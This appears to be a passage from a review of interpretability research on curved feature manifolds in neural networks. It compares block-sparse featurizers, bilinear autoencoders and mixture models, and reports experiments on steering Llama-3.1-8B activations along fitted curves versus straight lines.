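Jerpelea and Ananthram found that a block-sparse featurizer reduces the fragmentation of curves but doesn't eliminate it. They built data from 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved manifolds, with four present at a time. Their featurizer had 256 three-dimensional blocks and kept four active. They compared it with an SAE of the same parameter count, both as trained and with its latents regrouped afterward.

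| Method | R², features occur independently | R², some features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE with latents regrouped (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping relies on which latents fire together, so it recovers much of the structure when features are independent but works less well when they tend to occur together. This co-occurrence doesn't affect the block method.

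Each feature was represented by a single block in at least one of ten training runs, but in other runs many curved features split between two blocks. Changing the number of blocks didn't prevent this, even when there was exactly one block per feature. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split.

The two blocks usually represented perpendicular parts of the manifold, not separate stretches of it. Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 such pairs through training and found that both blocks started learning the same feature early, then moved apart. Once each block covers variation that the other misses, removing either would increase the error, so training keeps both. The researchers say they don't fully understand why the splits form.

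Their remedy is to make overlapping blocks compete. After an initial period of training, if two blocks use similar directions, only the one with the greater length can be active on a given input. Each block must then learn to represent the whole feature alone, and eventually only one of them represents it. This raised the share of manifolds the method recovered well from 77% to 90%.

Fixed block sizes create a different problem. A three-dimensional block sometimes represented up to three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training put many features in blocks of the wrong size. They also trained block-sparse featurizers on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and found that most features in those models split among several blocks.

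### Squared latents and mixtures

A bilinear autoencoder keeps single latents but makes each one respond to squared quantities. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build a latent's activity from terms such as

(w₁ · x)² + (w₂ · x)²

If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of a circle, this sum equals the squared radius at every angle. One latent can therefore detect the whole circle, and the two projections w₁ · x and w₂ · x give the position on it.

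The researchers trained these autoencoders on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. Latents that combined several squared terms reconstructed the activations better than latents with one term each. One latent responded selectively to years, but in the three dimensions they plotted, the years appeared as overlapping straight structures rather than a smooth curve. When they varied the sparsity penalty, only 15% to 50% of the structure of individual latents matched between autoencoders, while the overall subspace matched by more than 90% at similar levels of sparsity. They have not yet tested whether changing these latents changes the model's output.

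*From Directions to Regions* (2026) takes a third approach, a mixture of factor analysers. This method divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation, and describes an activation by how well each region fits it.

Fel and colleagues object that a mixture assumes each activation comes from one region, while a model adds several features together. If any two of 50 manifolds can occur at once, a mixture may need a separate region for each of the 1,225 pairs, whereas a sum needs only 50 blocks. On their artificial data, the mixture had an R² of 0.38, which rose to 0.88 when they summed the contributions of several regions. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that a mixture explained only about 55% of the variance in the activations, compared with more than 85% for the SAEs in their main analysis.

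### Steering along the curve

If the shape of a curve matters to the model, moving an activation along the curve should change the output differently from moving it in a straight line. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations through the average activations for increasing temperatures. The model's description of the weather changed smoothly, with probability shifting through words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot". They did not compare this with a straight path from the coldest average to the hottest.

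In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the curve from one answer to another, and did the same along a straight line between those two answers.

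Along the curve, the answer passed through the values in between, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability often jumped between values that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any weekday, month, letter or age.

A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of a flat circle, but its angle still passes Tuesday and Wednesday in order, so the circle alone would not explain these jumps. The jumps suggest that later layers also respond to other dimensions, in which the halfway point resembles Monday and Thursday more than the days between them. Word-statistics theory predicts such dimensions, because the faster waves bend the circle out of its plane.

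To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted another curve through the model's usual answer probabilities and added up how far the outputs strayed from it during steering. In a reverse test, they started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The last two columns of the table show how closely the path they found and a straight line each matched the curve in activation space (1 is a perfect match).

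| Quantity | Output deviation, steering along curve | Output deviation, straight line | Match with curve, path found by search | Match with curve, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the curve reduced the deviation by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Some of this advantage is to be expected, because the curve passes through the average activation for every answer in between and the straight line doesn't. A path made of short straight segments between neighbouring averages might do just as well, so the result supports following the order of the values more than any exact smooth shape. The reverse test is more informative because it searched only for particular outputs and still led back towards the curve, though the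 match was only moderate when the values were ages.

The experiment also steers the model late, at layer 28 of 32. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does most of its addition for such questions in layer 18, so the steering changes an answer that the model has already computed. The experiment therefore does not show that the model calculates by moving along the curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same advantage on a two-dimensional surface. They assigned words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model a long random walk through neighbouring squares, from which it learned the layout. Steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the predicted row but barely changed the column, and steering along the other axis did the reverse. Steering in a straight line again caused jumps.

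A straight path can also distort a quantity without skipping any values. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a language model that was predicting numbers from a normal distribution, moving the mean from 300 towards 700. By the time the mean reached 500, the straight path had made the predicted distribution much too wide, while the curved path had kept the spread close to its original 100.
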